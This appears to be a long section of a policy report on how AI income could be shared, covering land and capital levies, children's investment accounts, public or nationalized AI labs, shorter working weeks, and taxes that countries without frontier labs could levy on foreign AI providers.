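Landowners probably receive very little of today's AI income. Google spends about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment, and the rest includes land, buildings, cooling and power equipment. If land accounted for $5 of every $100 invested, a 5 percent return would pay the landowner 25 cents a year. The $65 of servers and networking equipment, replaced every six years, would cost almost $11 a year.

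Sites with a large grid connection are worth more where new connections take years, as in West London. American data centers use about 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 20,000 megawatts. If the shortage of connections earned landowners an extra $1 million a year in rent for each megawatt, a tax that took all of it would raise $20 billion, or $59 for each American. The extra rent would have to reach $6 million per megawatt to equal Nvidia's yearly profit.

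Long leases complicate a tax on land rent. If a lab has fixed its rent for twenty years, the lab, not the landowner, gains when the site becomes more valuable. Officials would have to tax the site at its current value and decide how the lab and the landowner should split the tax.

Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of total income, and the share has been fairly flat, according to research by Trammell and Patel that Growiec and colleagues cite. Five percent of US output is $1.6 trillion, or about $4,700 a person. Even a 100 percent tax on this income would cover less than half of the modest basic income described earlier, and property taxes already collect some of it.

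Land could become much more important if chips and robots become cheap to make. Companies would then compete mainly for places to put them and for energy and minerals. If the economy doubled and natural resources earned 20 percent of income, resource rent would be about $37,000 for each American. Trammell and Patel think a substantial rise in this rent may take a long time. Until then, a land tax would miss most of the profit from chips, models and market position.

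### Altman's levy on companies and land

Altman's plan, written four years before OpenAI offered the government a stake, would tax both kinds of wealth. It combines the yearly levy on large companies described earlier, payable in shares, with a levy on land at the same 2.5 percent rate, payable in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute the shares and cash to all 250 million adults. The table uses Altman's assumptions for a date ten years after the essay.

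| | Companies | Private land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15 percent fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly levy | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

The result is very close to the $13,500 in the essay. But more than half of it would come as shares, which a person without wages would have to sell to pay for food and rent. If everyone sold their shares, the market would have to absorb $2.1 trillion of shares a year, about 26 times what Anthropic raised in its record public offering.

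The assumed 15 percent fall in value looks too small. As the example of the plot shows, a permanent 2.5 percent tax lowers land prices by a third if buyers want a 5 percent return. Prices would fall by only 15 percent if buyers wanted a return of about 14 percent. Company shares would lose value in the same way, because the tax would shrink a shareholder's part of the company by 2.5 percent a year. After twenty years, a shareholder who bought no more shares would have 60 percent of their original stake. This is especially bad for investors in labs whose profits are far in the future. If land and shares both fell by a third, the payment would be about $10,700.

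Although the two rates are the same, the levy on companies harms investment more. It takes 2.5 percentage points from the return on each new data center, so one that earns 8 percent leaves its owners 5.5 percent. Altman would keep the rate well below companies' average growth and suggests a constitutional amendment to limit it. He also warns that companies would have a reason to pay out cash instead of reinvesting it. A company worth $1,000 that pays its shareholders $200 is then worth $800 and owes $20 instead of $25.

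Private companies with more than $1 billion of revenue could defer paying the levy until they went public, but only for a limited number of years. Those still private after that might have to pay in cash. At its current valuation, OpenAI would owe about $31 billion a year, on top of the large shortfall it already expects.

Altman would introduce the full rates only after the economy had grown by 50 percent. At 15 percent annual growth that takes about three years, but at 2 percent it takes about twenty. If AI replaced many workers without making the economy grow quickly, people would wait a long time for the full payment.

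### Investment accounts for American children

The United States has already begun giving children capital, on a much smaller scale. On October 1, 2026, the Treasury automatically opened Trump Accounts for 60 million children, bringing the total to about 70 million (Greene 2026, *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts*). The government can therefore register almost every child, but it has had more trouble getting money to them.

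Citizens born from 2025 to 2028 qualify for a single $1,000 deposit, but the IRS (2026) requires a parent or another eligible adult to apply. About 1.7 million children, a quarter of those eligible, had received the money by early December, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). A similar grant program in Maine enrolled about 40 percent of children when parents had to sign up. Congress could probably reach many more children by letting the Treasury pay without an application.

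More than 27 million accounts hold just over $9 billion, an average of roughly $340 each. Much of this came from philanthropists, who by early October had given twice as much as the government. Family and friends can contribute up to $5,000 a year for each child (Ramesh 2026, *Trump Accounts draw more than $1 billion in family contributions*). The next table shows what different deposits would grow to, after inflation but before tax, and the income from withdrawing 4 percent a year at age 40.

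| Deposits | Yearly return | Value at 20 | Value at 40 | Yearly income at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 at birth | 5% | $2,653 | $7,040 | $282 |
| $1,000 at birth | 2% | $1,486 | $2,208 | $88 |
| $1,000 at birth and $5,000 a year for 18 years | 5% | about $158,000 | about $419,000 | about $16,700 |

The accounts therefore do most for families who can already save. A child whose parents contribute the maximum could have an income just above today's poverty line at 40, while one who receives only the government's deposit would have $282.

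A larger public deposit could change this at relatively low cost. At a 5 percent return, $57,000 deposited at birth would grow to about $400,000 by age 40, enough to pay $16,000 a year. With about 3.5 million births a year, the deposits would cost about $200 billion annually, compared with $3.5 trillion for the modest basic income. But the first recipients would wait forty years, and nobody born before the program started would get anything.

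The 2 percent row assumes that capital still earns 5 percent overall, but three of those percentage points go to the owners of companies that have not yet listed. The children's accounts can hold only certain low-cost index funds, according to PLANADVISER, and such funds generally buy a company's shares after it lists. At 2 percent, the account would be worth less than a third as much at age 40 as it would at 5 percent.

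Anthropic's listing shows how large the missed gains can be. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91. The public offer price was $83, more than 28 times as high, and trading opened at $111.50. At the offer price, employees' options and other share awards were worth close to $250 billion, about 27 times as much as everything in the children's accounts.

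Index funds got some of this gain indirectly, because they own shares in Amazon and Google, which together hold 28 percent of Anthropic. Donated shares could give children more. Elon Musk has promised every American child one SpaceX share next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). If OpenAI donated shares before it listed, children would also benefit from any rise in its value before the listing, though Congress would probably have to allow the accounts to hold those shares.

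The accounts also suit retirement better than a life without wages. From January 1 of the year the child turns 18, they largely follow the rules for a traditional retirement account, which generally add a 10 percent tax to withdrawals before age 59½. Holders can still empty the account if they pay that tax. A child who received only the $1,000 could withdraw about $2,400 at 18, but would then have nothing left in the account.

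### Shares that people cannot sell

Without wages, many people would have to sell any shares they received, and people who were already rich would buy them. Suppose 100 people each receive shares worth $10,000 that pay $400 a year. If 80 of them sell to the other 20 in equal amounts, each buyer ends up with $2,000 a year and the sellers have no capital income. Growiec and colleagues conclude that universal basic capital would no longer reduce inequality effectively if people could transfer or accumulate their holdings.

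Altman's plan only partly protects against this. It would forbid people to sell or borrow against future payments from the fund, but they could apparently sell shares they had already received. Citizens would own half of each large company after 28 years if everyone kept their shares, but the levy would not spread ownership if everyone sold their shares as soon as they received them.

John Roemer's coupons are stricter because nobody can sell or inherit them. Holders would choose their own investments, so some could still do better than others. Someone who put all their coupons into an AI lab that failed would lose the income from them.

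Another design, Garman's "supershares," avoids that risk. As Growiec and colleagues describe it, large companies would transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal shares in itself to everyone. A company's contribution could depend on its domestic sales, so it could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters abroad. The fund resembles the one in the Sanders bill, but each person would own shares in their own name. A legislature would probably find it harder to cancel those shares than to leave a dividend out of the budget, as Alaska's legislature can.

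A share that nobody can sell is worth little to its holder while the company pays no dividend, and most AI labs are unlikely to pay one soon. The fund could sell some shares on everyone's behalf and replace them through a yearly levy. Suppose it received Altman's 2.5 percent of each company every year and then sold 4 percent of its holdings to pay citizens. If *s* is the part of each company it owns, its stake would level off where

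*s* = 0.96 × (0.975*s* + 0.025)

This gives a stake of 37.5 percent. Using Altman's figure of $85 trillion for the companies' value, each adult would eventually receive about $5,300 a year in cash, compared with $8,500 if the fund handed out every new share immediately. In return for the smaller payment, the public would keep more than a third of every large company. But the payments would start very low, because the fund would take about ten years to build half that stake.

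A ban on selling would also prevent the people it protects from using their capital to pay for an operation or start a business. Some would try to borrow against their future payments. Courts could refuse to enforce such loans, but a lender could still press the borrower for money whenever a payment arrived.

Landlords might take part of the payments too. If every tenant in a crowded city received an extra $5,000 a year, they would bid against one another for the same homes and rents would rise. A land tax would recover some of that increase, which is a good reason to combine the tax with a capital dividend, as Altman proposed.

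## Common ownership, full automation and publicly built AI

Giving everyone shares would spread the income from companies, but the companies would still produce for profit. Aaron Bastani thinks production for profit is the obstacle to abundance. He is the only one of these writers to make ownership central, while Srnicek and Williams, Gorz and Weeks are more concerned with freeing people from work. All of them wrote before ChatGPT was released.

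| Program | Who owns the machines | What the state does | What organized labor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani | Worker-owned firms at first, then everyone in common | Provides basic services and runs local banks | Wins political power |
| Srnicek and Williams | Left open | Pays a basic income, subsidizes automation, directs research | Accepts automation in return for shorter hours |
| Gorz | Not part of the plan | Cuts working hours in stages and protects purchasing power | Campaigns for the cuts but cannot carry them out alone |
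| Weeks | Not part of the plan | Guarantees an income | Campaigns for less work as well as better work |

### Is AI scarce because companies own it?

Bastani argues that when goods become plentiful, falling prices threaten profits, so companies hold supply back, and that common ownership would end this rationing. Quillette's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), a hostile review by a free-market economist, quotes his claim that "capitalism pursues a form of rationing in order to ensure profits."

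History mostly contradicts this. In 1800 an hour of bright artificial light cost about $150 in today's money, according to UnHerd, and it became almost free while private companies were selling it. Quillette adds that companies whose product becomes abundant sell more at a lower margin, or give it away and earn money from something else, as Google and Facebook did. AI has followed the same pattern so far, with private companies repeatedly cutting the price of a given level of performance.

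However, Bastani is right about one part of AI, the trained model, which is a file that a lab could copy for almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. A lab that keeps the file secret is rationing it to recover the cost of training, much as a drug company relies on a patent.

Running the model requires expensive hardware because the whole file has to fit into the fast memory of AI chips. Suppose a suitable server costs $420,000, lasts six years and uses $12,000 of electricity a year. It then costs $82,000 a year in total. If 1,000 people share it for occasional questions, that is $82 each per year. If 20 people keep it busy with agents that work all day, it is $4,100 each. Common ownership could make the model free to use, but it would not produce more chips, so someone would still have to decide whose requests wait.

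O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, doubt that efficiency leads to abundance. They argue that when a factory becomes more efficient, people produce and consume more instead of keeping the savings. They would treat AI as a commons, a resource managed for everyone's benefit, but also cap the use of natural resources. A strict cap on electricity would make AI scarce regardless of who owned it.

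Bastani's practical program is poorly suited to frontier AI. As Quillette describes it, public bodies would favor worker-owned suppliers, perhaps only those within ten kilometers, and state-owned local banks would finance such firms, with limits on how much they could lend and where. A town could buy its school meals this way, but hardly any town has a frontier lab that close. A local bank also could not replace the roughly $35 billion of debt that financed the chips one company leases to Anthropic. Quillette also warns that lending on political criteria invites patronage, which is a reasonable objection to any plan in which officials choose the borrowers.

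Bastani prefers free basic services to a basic income, and that idea is more useful here because access to AI could be one of those services. Giving every American occasional use of a good model would cost about $28 billion a year, at $82 a person. That is less than a hundredth of the cost of the modest basic income described earlier, but people would still need money for food and rent.

### Investors already want full automation

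In *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams expect their four demands (full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic) to reinforce one another. A basic income would let people refuse bad jobs, so employers would have to raise pay for those jobs and would have more reason to automate them.

Demanding automation made some sense in 2015. Fewer than a tenth of the American companies that could benefit from industrial robots had installed them, and Srnicek and Williams thought cheap labor was part of the reason. A company that can hire someone for $20,000 a year won't buy a machine that costs $25,000 a year, but it will if wages rise to $30,000. They therefore wanted higher minimum wages, along with state subsidies and research into machines that replace workers.

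Investors have since begun to fund automation themselves. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone expect to spend more than $700 billion this year, so a left-wing campaign for AI that can do office work would add very little. Demanding full automation could still matter for cleaning, care and other physical work, where pay is low and robots are less capable.

The AI boom also weakens the book's case for public investment. Srnicek and Williams argue that private capital avoids risky technology and that states paid for the major breakthroughs, including the internet and satellite navigation. Public research helped create AI too, but private investors have put enormous sums into frontier models despite heavy losses. Since companies are willing to take the risk, anyone who wants the public to direct AI now has to argue that they are building the wrong things or keeping too much of the benefit.

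Srnicek and Williams do not include common ownership among their four demands. They predict that under present political conditions the gains from automation will go to "wealthy owners", and that any basic income would almost certainly be below the poverty line. Yet they leave how to collectivize automated industry to future research. This is the main weakness of their program today, because investors are pursuing full automation without any commitment to a basic income.

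They also call a basic income relatively easy to finance through some mix of taxes on consumption, carbon, inheritance and the rich, plus cuts to military spending and subsidies. That is too optimistic, because even the modest basic income would need a 16.5 percent tax on everything Americans buy if it relied on that tax alone.

### Fewer hours for the same pay

Gorz proposed cutting the working year from about 1,600 hours to 1,000 over fifteen years, with no loss of purchasing power. Hourly pay would have to rise by 60 percent. He estimated productivity growth at 3 to 4 percent a year. At 3.5 percent, output per hour rises by 68 percent in fifteen years, so the plan is affordable if workers receive nearly all of the gain.

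Gorz would cut working hours every four or five years, because employers could largely cancel out small cuts. A 2 percent cut is less than ten minutes a day, and a company can recover that by making people work slightly faster.

OpenAI now supports a milder version. Its April policy paper recommends trials of a 32-hour, four-day week with no loss in pay that "hold output and service levels constant", according to Business Today's *OpenAI calls for 4-day workweek, capital taxes* (2026). In *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, Angelo (2026) compares the idea to one from Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase.

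People have to produce 25 percent more per hour to produce as much in 32 hours as in 40. Suppose AI makes this possible at a company with 100 workers, each paid $1,000 a week. The company can give everyone Friday off and keep paying $100,000 a week, or it can dismiss 20 people, keep the rest on five days and pay $80,000. Even if a successful trial showed that the four-day week works, the company would still save $20,000 a week by dismissing workers instead.

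Trials of a shorter working week have gone well. In Britain's largest, in 2022, 61 organizations with about 2,900 workers cut hours without cutting pay for six months, and 56 of them continued afterwards. But the organizations volunteered, so many probably already expected a shorter week to suit them. Few of them had to choose between cutting hours and dismissing workers, as employers would with capable AI.

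Iceland went further because of its unions. After trials with about 2,500 public employees between 2015 and 2019, the unions negotiated shorter hours, or the right to ask for them, for most of the country's workers. About nine in ten Icelandic workers belong to a union, compared with about one in ten in the United States.

Spencer (2022) warns in *A Four‐Day Working Week* that campaigners who rely on the "business case" for shorter hours ignore workers' need for bargaining power. A digest of the argument in The Political Quarterly describes workers who in effect gave up some freedom on the job to get their four-day week. Weeks argues similarly in New Labor Forum that employers tend to turn demands for better work into more intense work.

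Many people also need money more than time. According to The Political Quarterly, about a third of British workers want shorter hours, and only a third of those, or about one worker in nine, would accept less pay. People who already can't get enough hours may see a four-day week as a threat.

Srnicek and Williams suggest that unions accept automation in return for a shorter week. Their closest precedent is the dockworkers on the US West Coast, who let employers automate in exchange for higher wages and fewer job cuts. The dockworkers could bargain because they could stop trade through the ports. An insurance clerk whose work a model can already do has much less bargaining power, so unions would have to make this deal before the automation happens. Gorz thought unions could not shorten working hours without government policy, and he feared that they might protect only people with permanent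 jobs.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models deliver part of what Bastani wants without anyone seizing a company, because anybody can copy, study and adapt them. The best ones come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and are some months behind the leading American models. That delay matters to a company competing at the frontier, but a school or a small business can do a great deal with last year's best model.

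Open weights also push prices down, because any cloud company can offer the same model. In the earlier example, a customer pays $100 for a lab's model and the lab spends $60 of that on rented computing. If competition from an open-weight model cuts the price to $70, the customer saves $30, but the owner of the chips still gets $60. Open-weight models therefore reduce the labs' profits much more than those of the companies that own the chips.

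Public shareholding conflicts with open weights. A government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever customers switched to a free open-weight model, and it might be tempted to restrict such models on safety grounds. Some of the safety concerns are real, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and the developer can't recall it. A government without shares could judge the danger with less of a conflict of interest.

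The supply of open models depends on companies that release them for their own reasons, such as attracting developers or undercutting a rival, and that can stop at any time. Alibaba has published many of its models but did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025. The public can keep using models that have already been released, but someone has to pay to train new ones.

### Public models and public computers

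Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier want governments to pay for some of that training. In their "AI Public Option", public institutions would develop and run models under democratic control, and private companies would have to match or beat those models to win business. Sanders and Schneier compare this to a public health insurer that competes with private ones. If a public model cost $5 a month and was good enough for most tasks, a company charging $20 would have to offer something worth the extra $15.

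Sanders and Schneier give the example of Apertus, a Swiss model that public researchers trained on a public supercomputer with appropriately licensed data. They say it far surpasses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in transparency, sustainability and compliance with European law, but does not seriously compete with them in performance. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which implies about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is too few for Apertus to count as a large model under Senator Sanders's bill. Courts or schools might still prefer Apertus because they can find out what went into it, but it gives OpenAI and Anthropic little reason to lower their prices.

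Public AI projects have far smaller budgets than the largest technology companies. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer cost about 100 million francs, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend in about an hour and a half. Britain's Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or less than four hours of their spending. In 2023 a US government task force proposed a national AI research resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, which the four companies spend in 31 hours. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft provided some of the computing and other support for a pilot that began in 2024.

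These programs are worthwhile because they give scientists computing power they could not otherwise afford, but they are far too small to serve a whole population or to train a frontier model every year. A government would get more for its money by running open-weight models on public computers and adapting them to local needs. It would depend on a foreign company for new versions but could keep using the version it had.

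A public AI service would also depend on foreign chips. *Inventing the Future* describes Cybersyn, a project in Chile in the early 1970s that was meant to connect factories to a national planning system while letting workers help run them. US hostility made it nearly impossible to buy new computers, and the project could use only one mainframe, so its builders relied on telex machines. The network still helped the government get around blockades during a truck owners' strike in 1972, but a military coup ended the project the next year. A public AI service that runs on American chips would be exposed to the same kind of US pressure.

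Several countries could share the cost of a larger laboratory. Supporters often point to CERN, the European center for particle physics, but CERN's yearly budget is about what the four companies spend in a day. A gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs roughly $50 billion to build, so matching the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2025 would cost about $95 billion. If 25 countries split that equally, each would pay $3.8 billion, which rich countries could afford. But they would have to replace the servers after about six years, and by then OpenAI plans to have several times as much capacity.

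A shared laboratory might also slow the race that Tan describes, because its members would share the gains. But this works only if the United States and China both join, since they are the main competitors. A laboratory without them could still provide independent research and a useful public model.

### Nationalizing the labs

A government could also take over an existing lab completely. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies and expects governments to gain influence gradually, through equity stakes, subsidies, purchasing and control over computing power. Full ownership would give governments much more influence, allowing them to publish model weights, direct research toward medicine, or delay a dangerous model without asking shareholders.

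Nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic at a fair price would be a poor way to raise money, so the case for it has to rest on control. Borrowing the $2.75 trillion that the two companies are worth would cost $124 billion a year at 4.5 percent interest, or about $362 per American. A 4 percent payout would give each American only $322. The government would also take on Anthropic's promise to spend at least $231 billion with Google and Amazon, and many of the researchers could leave.

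Control is also the main danger. If machines did most of the work, a government that owned the labs could become the main producer, the source of most people's income and the operator of the AI systems they confide in. Kalash warns that bad nationalization could politicize models and turn them into tools of surveillance. In a related criticism of *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, a philosopher's paper, *A Brave New World in the Making*, argues that the luxury communists give up work as the root of democratic agency and end up with something like a centrally ruled world. People who cannot strike, and who get their income from the government they want to oppose, would have little protection beyond their vote and the courts.

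Private owners could abuse the same power, but today customers can switch companies, and the government can regulate them all. A state monopoly would remove both protections. Kalash would keep public shares in a separate fund, limit or suspend their voting rights, and give the government no special power to direct what models produce. These are good rules for a small stake, but they would defeat the purpose of nationalization, because its supporters want the government to direct the company.

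Spreading control among several public bodies would be safer. Universities, cities and national governments could each run their own models, and employees could have a say in what they build. The best precedent in *Inventing the Future* is a 1,200-page plan drawn up in the 1970s by workers facing job cuts at Lucas Aerospace, a British company that mainly made military components. They proposed 150 socially useful products, including medical equipment and renewable energy. Management resisted and the plan fell short of its goals, but it slowed the job losses. Employees can evidently identify other products their company could make, but they need an owner or a government that will listen.

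The Chinese government has gained a great deal of control over AI without owning the labs. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a listed company. But the government finances chip production, and since 2023 it has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". State bodies also hold 1 percent stakes with special rights in parts of some large internet companies.

The Chinese labs still compete with one another, and their open-weight models are available worldwide. A democratic government could support open models in the same way without copying the censorship. But the profits of China's private labs belong to their owners, and Chinese citizens receive no dividend from them.

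## Countries that use frontier AI but do not own it

Most countries have neither a leading lab nor a large stake in one. Their companies buy AI from abroad, and their governments have to support the people it replaces.

Suppose a British online retailer employs 100 people at £35,000 a year each to answer customers' questions. The government collects about £1.08 million a year from these jobs through income tax and national insurance, Britain's payroll tax. The staff cost the retailer £3.95 million a year, including the employer's share of national insurance. The retailer then replaces them with a model from an American lab, which it pays £1.5 million a year.

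The retailer's profit rises by £2.45 million, and corporation tax at 25 percent takes £612,500 of that. The government is therefore about £465,000 a year worse off, before counting any unemployment benefits. The £1.5 million paid to the lab leaves the country almost untaxed, because the retailer deducts it as a cost and the lab can sell from abroad. If the lab later raises its price to £3.5 million, the retailer still has no reason to rehire anyone, and the government's loss grows to about £965,000.

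The US government could make up such a loss by taxing the lab or its shareholders, but Britain cannot tax most of them.

### A simulation of the foreign rent

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses 2,000 simulated households to model a country that relies on frontier AI it does not own. Automation earns income there through robots and AI. The robots work inside the country, and companies can always buy more of them, so competition pushes their return down to the normal level. The AI does office and professional work, and its foreign owner charges a markup equal to a quarter of what that part of the economy produces. This markup is an economic rent of about 13 percent of national output, and it leaves the country every year as a licence fee.

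| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital, share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on automation | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on local AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Levy and robot tax, with servers at home | 5.2% | 48% |

Corporate tax raises almost nothing because companies deduct the licence fee and competition removes most of their remaining profit. The robot tax is easy to collect but does not capture the rent. Moving most of the AI servers abroad changes none of the long-run results.

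Foreign ownership grows because the AI owner spends its fee on shares in local companies. If it takes £13 of every £100 the country produces and reinvests the money there each year, it gradually buys most of the economy. A withholding tax slows this more than the levy does because it falls entirely on the foreign owner, from whom it raises 4 percent of output. A 10 percent levy that raises 3.7 percent of output must fall on income worth 37 percent of output, and the foreign owner's fee is only 13 points of that.

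Wossnig also concludes that token taxes largely fail to capture the rent, because labs can redefine a token and counting tokens does not measure value. Wossnig's model contains no tokens, so it does not test this claim. The objection applies to a fixed charge per token, but not to the 10 percent surcharge that Irwin and colleagues propose, which closely resembles Wossnig's own levy.

The ownership figures are the least reliable results. In the main version, the foreign owner can spend its rent only on local assets. When Wossnig lets it take all the rent home as goods, it ends up owning none of the country's capital, but output falls to about 70 percent of its previous level because less money goes into local investment. Foreign ownership could also exceed 69 percent if the AI owner gained more pricing power.

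The size of the rent is also an assumption. Thirteen percent of British output is about $520 billion a year, more than four times the current worldwide sales of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Wossnig has not checked his model's results against data on actual AI profits or foreign investment. The ranking of the taxes is more credible because it mostly follows from what each tax falls on, and it stayed the same when he varied the markup from 10 to 40 percent.

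A lab would also try to avoid these taxes. When the simulated owner can book part of its rent in a low-tax country, revenue from the strongest combination of taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. If the owner responds to the levy and the withholding tax by offering less capable AI, output is about a fifth lower than it would have been.

### Digital services taxes

The closest thing to Wossnig's levy is a digital services tax, which takes a percentage of what a large technology company earns from users in a country, even if the company has no office there. Nineteen countries had one in late 2025, according to EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*. The revenue figures below come from CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026). CCIA is a technology lobby that opposes these taxes, but it takes most of its numbers from governments.

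| Country | Main rate | Revenue in 2025 | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | $1.25 billion | $18 |
| France | 3% | $875 million | $13 |
| Italy | 3% | $720 million | $12 |
| Spain | 3% | $463 million | $9 |
| Austria | 5% | $155 million | $17 |

These taxes are cheap to run. Britain's cost £6.3 million to set up, and the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) found no avoidance or fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026) reported that receipts rose 17 percent to £944 million in the 2025–26 tax year. Only 32 companies paid, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026).

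But the British tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so it generally doesn't apply to the retailer's £1.5 million payment for a model. In September 2026 a group of British organizations urged the prime minister to extend the tax to AI companies, in a letter Tax Justice UK published as *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax say civil society leaders* (2026). If British customers account for 4 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales, a 2 percent tax would raise about $94 million, or $1.35 per resident. If sales matched Peterson's demanding case, the tax would raise $32 per resident.

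Even the $94 million is too high under the present rules, which reduce the tax for services with an operating margin below 2.5 percent. This relief is meant to keep the tax from driving low-margin services out of business, but it also means that a lab with an operating loss, as Anthropic had in the first half of 2026, would probably owe little or nothing. To get revenue from AI soon, Parliament would have to extend the tax to labs and remove the relief for them.

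Labs would probably pass more of the tax on to customers than social media companies do. EconoFact explains that if showing another advertisement costs Facebook almost nothing, the tax doesn't change the most profitable price, so Facebook's shareholders bear the tax. Running an AI model, however, uses expensive chips and electricity. If an answer costs a lab 60 cents to produce, a 10 percent levy on revenue raises the price it must charge to cover that cost from 60 to 67 cents. British companies and consumers would therefore pay part of the levy.

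### American retaliation

The main obstacle to these taxes is the US government, which regards them as discrimination against American companies. Canada abandoned its digital services tax after an American tariff threat, and India dropped its tax on digital advertising, according to Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026). Turkey cut its rate from 7.5 to 5 percent this year and will halve the new rate in 2027, according to Euronews' *Taxing tech* (2026).

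In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on U.S. companies, even one with a trade deal, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax on U.S. companies* (2026). His legal power to impose such tariffs immediately is doubtful, because in February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he imposed under an emergency law. But the government can impose tariffs after a formal trade investigation. In July Trump announced such an investigation into the European Union over its fines on technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

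At present, Britain would risk a lot of trade for little revenue. It sells roughly £60 billion of goods a year to the United States, over sixty times what its digital services tax raises. If the rent grew to the 3.7 percent of British output that Wossnig assumes, it would be worth about £110 billion a year. Wossnig therefore thinks the case for accepting retaliation gets stronger as automation advances. But by then Britain would depend more heavily on American models, and the US government could threaten to cut off access to them.

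The European Union would be harder to bully than any one of its members. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* that the tax is part of a plan for the Union's 2028–2034 budget. But European governments disagree on how heavily to tax digital services. Germany has considered a 10 percent tax on digital advertising, while France's National Assembly voted down a budget bill in November 2025 that would have doubled the French digital services tax to 6 percent, according to the Tax Foundation.

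Value-added tax (VAT) is less likely to provoke retaliation because it applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike. Bunn recommends it partly for that reason in *Digital Services Taxes State of Play*. British consumers already pay 20 percent VAT on an AI subscription from abroad. But the retailer can reclaim VAT on its purchases, so the tax doesn't replace the revenue from the 100 jobs. Banks and insurers generally can't reclaim it, so one that bought the same £1.5 million model would owe £300,000.

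### The minimum tax and withholding

The global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, is supposed to make multinationals with more than €750 million of revenue pay at least 15 percent on their profits in every country. If a lab books £100 of profit in a country that charges 5 percent, that country may collect the missing £10. If it does not, the original rules let other countries collect it. In January 2026 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from this collection by other countries, because the United States has its own minimum tax.

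The exemption weakens the system, but Britain would have gained little from the stricter version. A minimum tax affects how much tax a company pays on its profits but does not require it to book those profits where its customers are. If the lab books its British profits in Ireland and pays 15 percent tax on them there, the revenue goes to Ireland.

A withholding tax would collect the money before it left the country. The retailer would deduct 30 percent, or £450,000, from its £1.5 million payment and send it to the British government, which would almost cover the government's original loss. But Wossnig notes that tax treaties commonly cap such taxes at about 15 percent or much less. Britain's treaties with the United States and Ireland set the rate for royalties at zero, and a payment for using an online model often doesn't count as a royalty.

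Britain could try to renegotiate the treaties, but they also protect British companies that earn royalties abroad. Many contracts require the customer to cover any withholding tax. Under such a contract, the British retailer would have to pay £2.14 million for the lab to receive its £1.5 million, so the retailer would bear the entire tax.

A country without a lab can also try to reduce the rent by encouraging competition. In Wossnig's model, if open-weight models drive the markup to zero, the foreign owner has no rent to spend on buying local companies. The government collects no levy either. But if an open model cut the retailer's bill from £1.5 million to £1 million, £500,000 would stay in Britain, and the government would collect a quarter of that in corporation tax. Britain has less reason than the United States to protect the labs' profits, and supporting open models doesn't invite a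 tariff.

### Buying shares in foreign AI

A government that can't tax the rent can buy part of the companies that receive it. The Gulf states have done this most. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes how Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, took over a large stake in Anthropic from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2024. MGX, also from Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI that year, and Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. Both later invested in xAI.

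Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in that fundraising, so an early buyer who invested $1 billion got about 0.55 percent of the company. If dilution had reduced that stake to 0.4 percent by the November listing, it was worth $6 billion at that point.

A country could usefully aim to own the same share of the labs as it contributes to their sales. If British customers provide 4 percent of the revenue, a 4 percent stake would return roughly the profit the labs make on them. At current valuations, 4 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost $110 billion, or about $1,600 per British resident. But much of the profit may go to chip makers and cloud companies. Senator Sanders's office implies a value of $14 trillion for all the AI businesses his bill covers, and a 4 percent stake in those would cost $560 billion, or about $8,000 per resident.

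Britain would have to borrow that money, while Norway already has it. The finance minister valued the technology holdings at risk in the ethics dispute at $230 billion, or about $41,000 for each Norwegian. Norway could use its share of AI profits to make up for lost wage taxes, although a crash would hit a large part of its savings.

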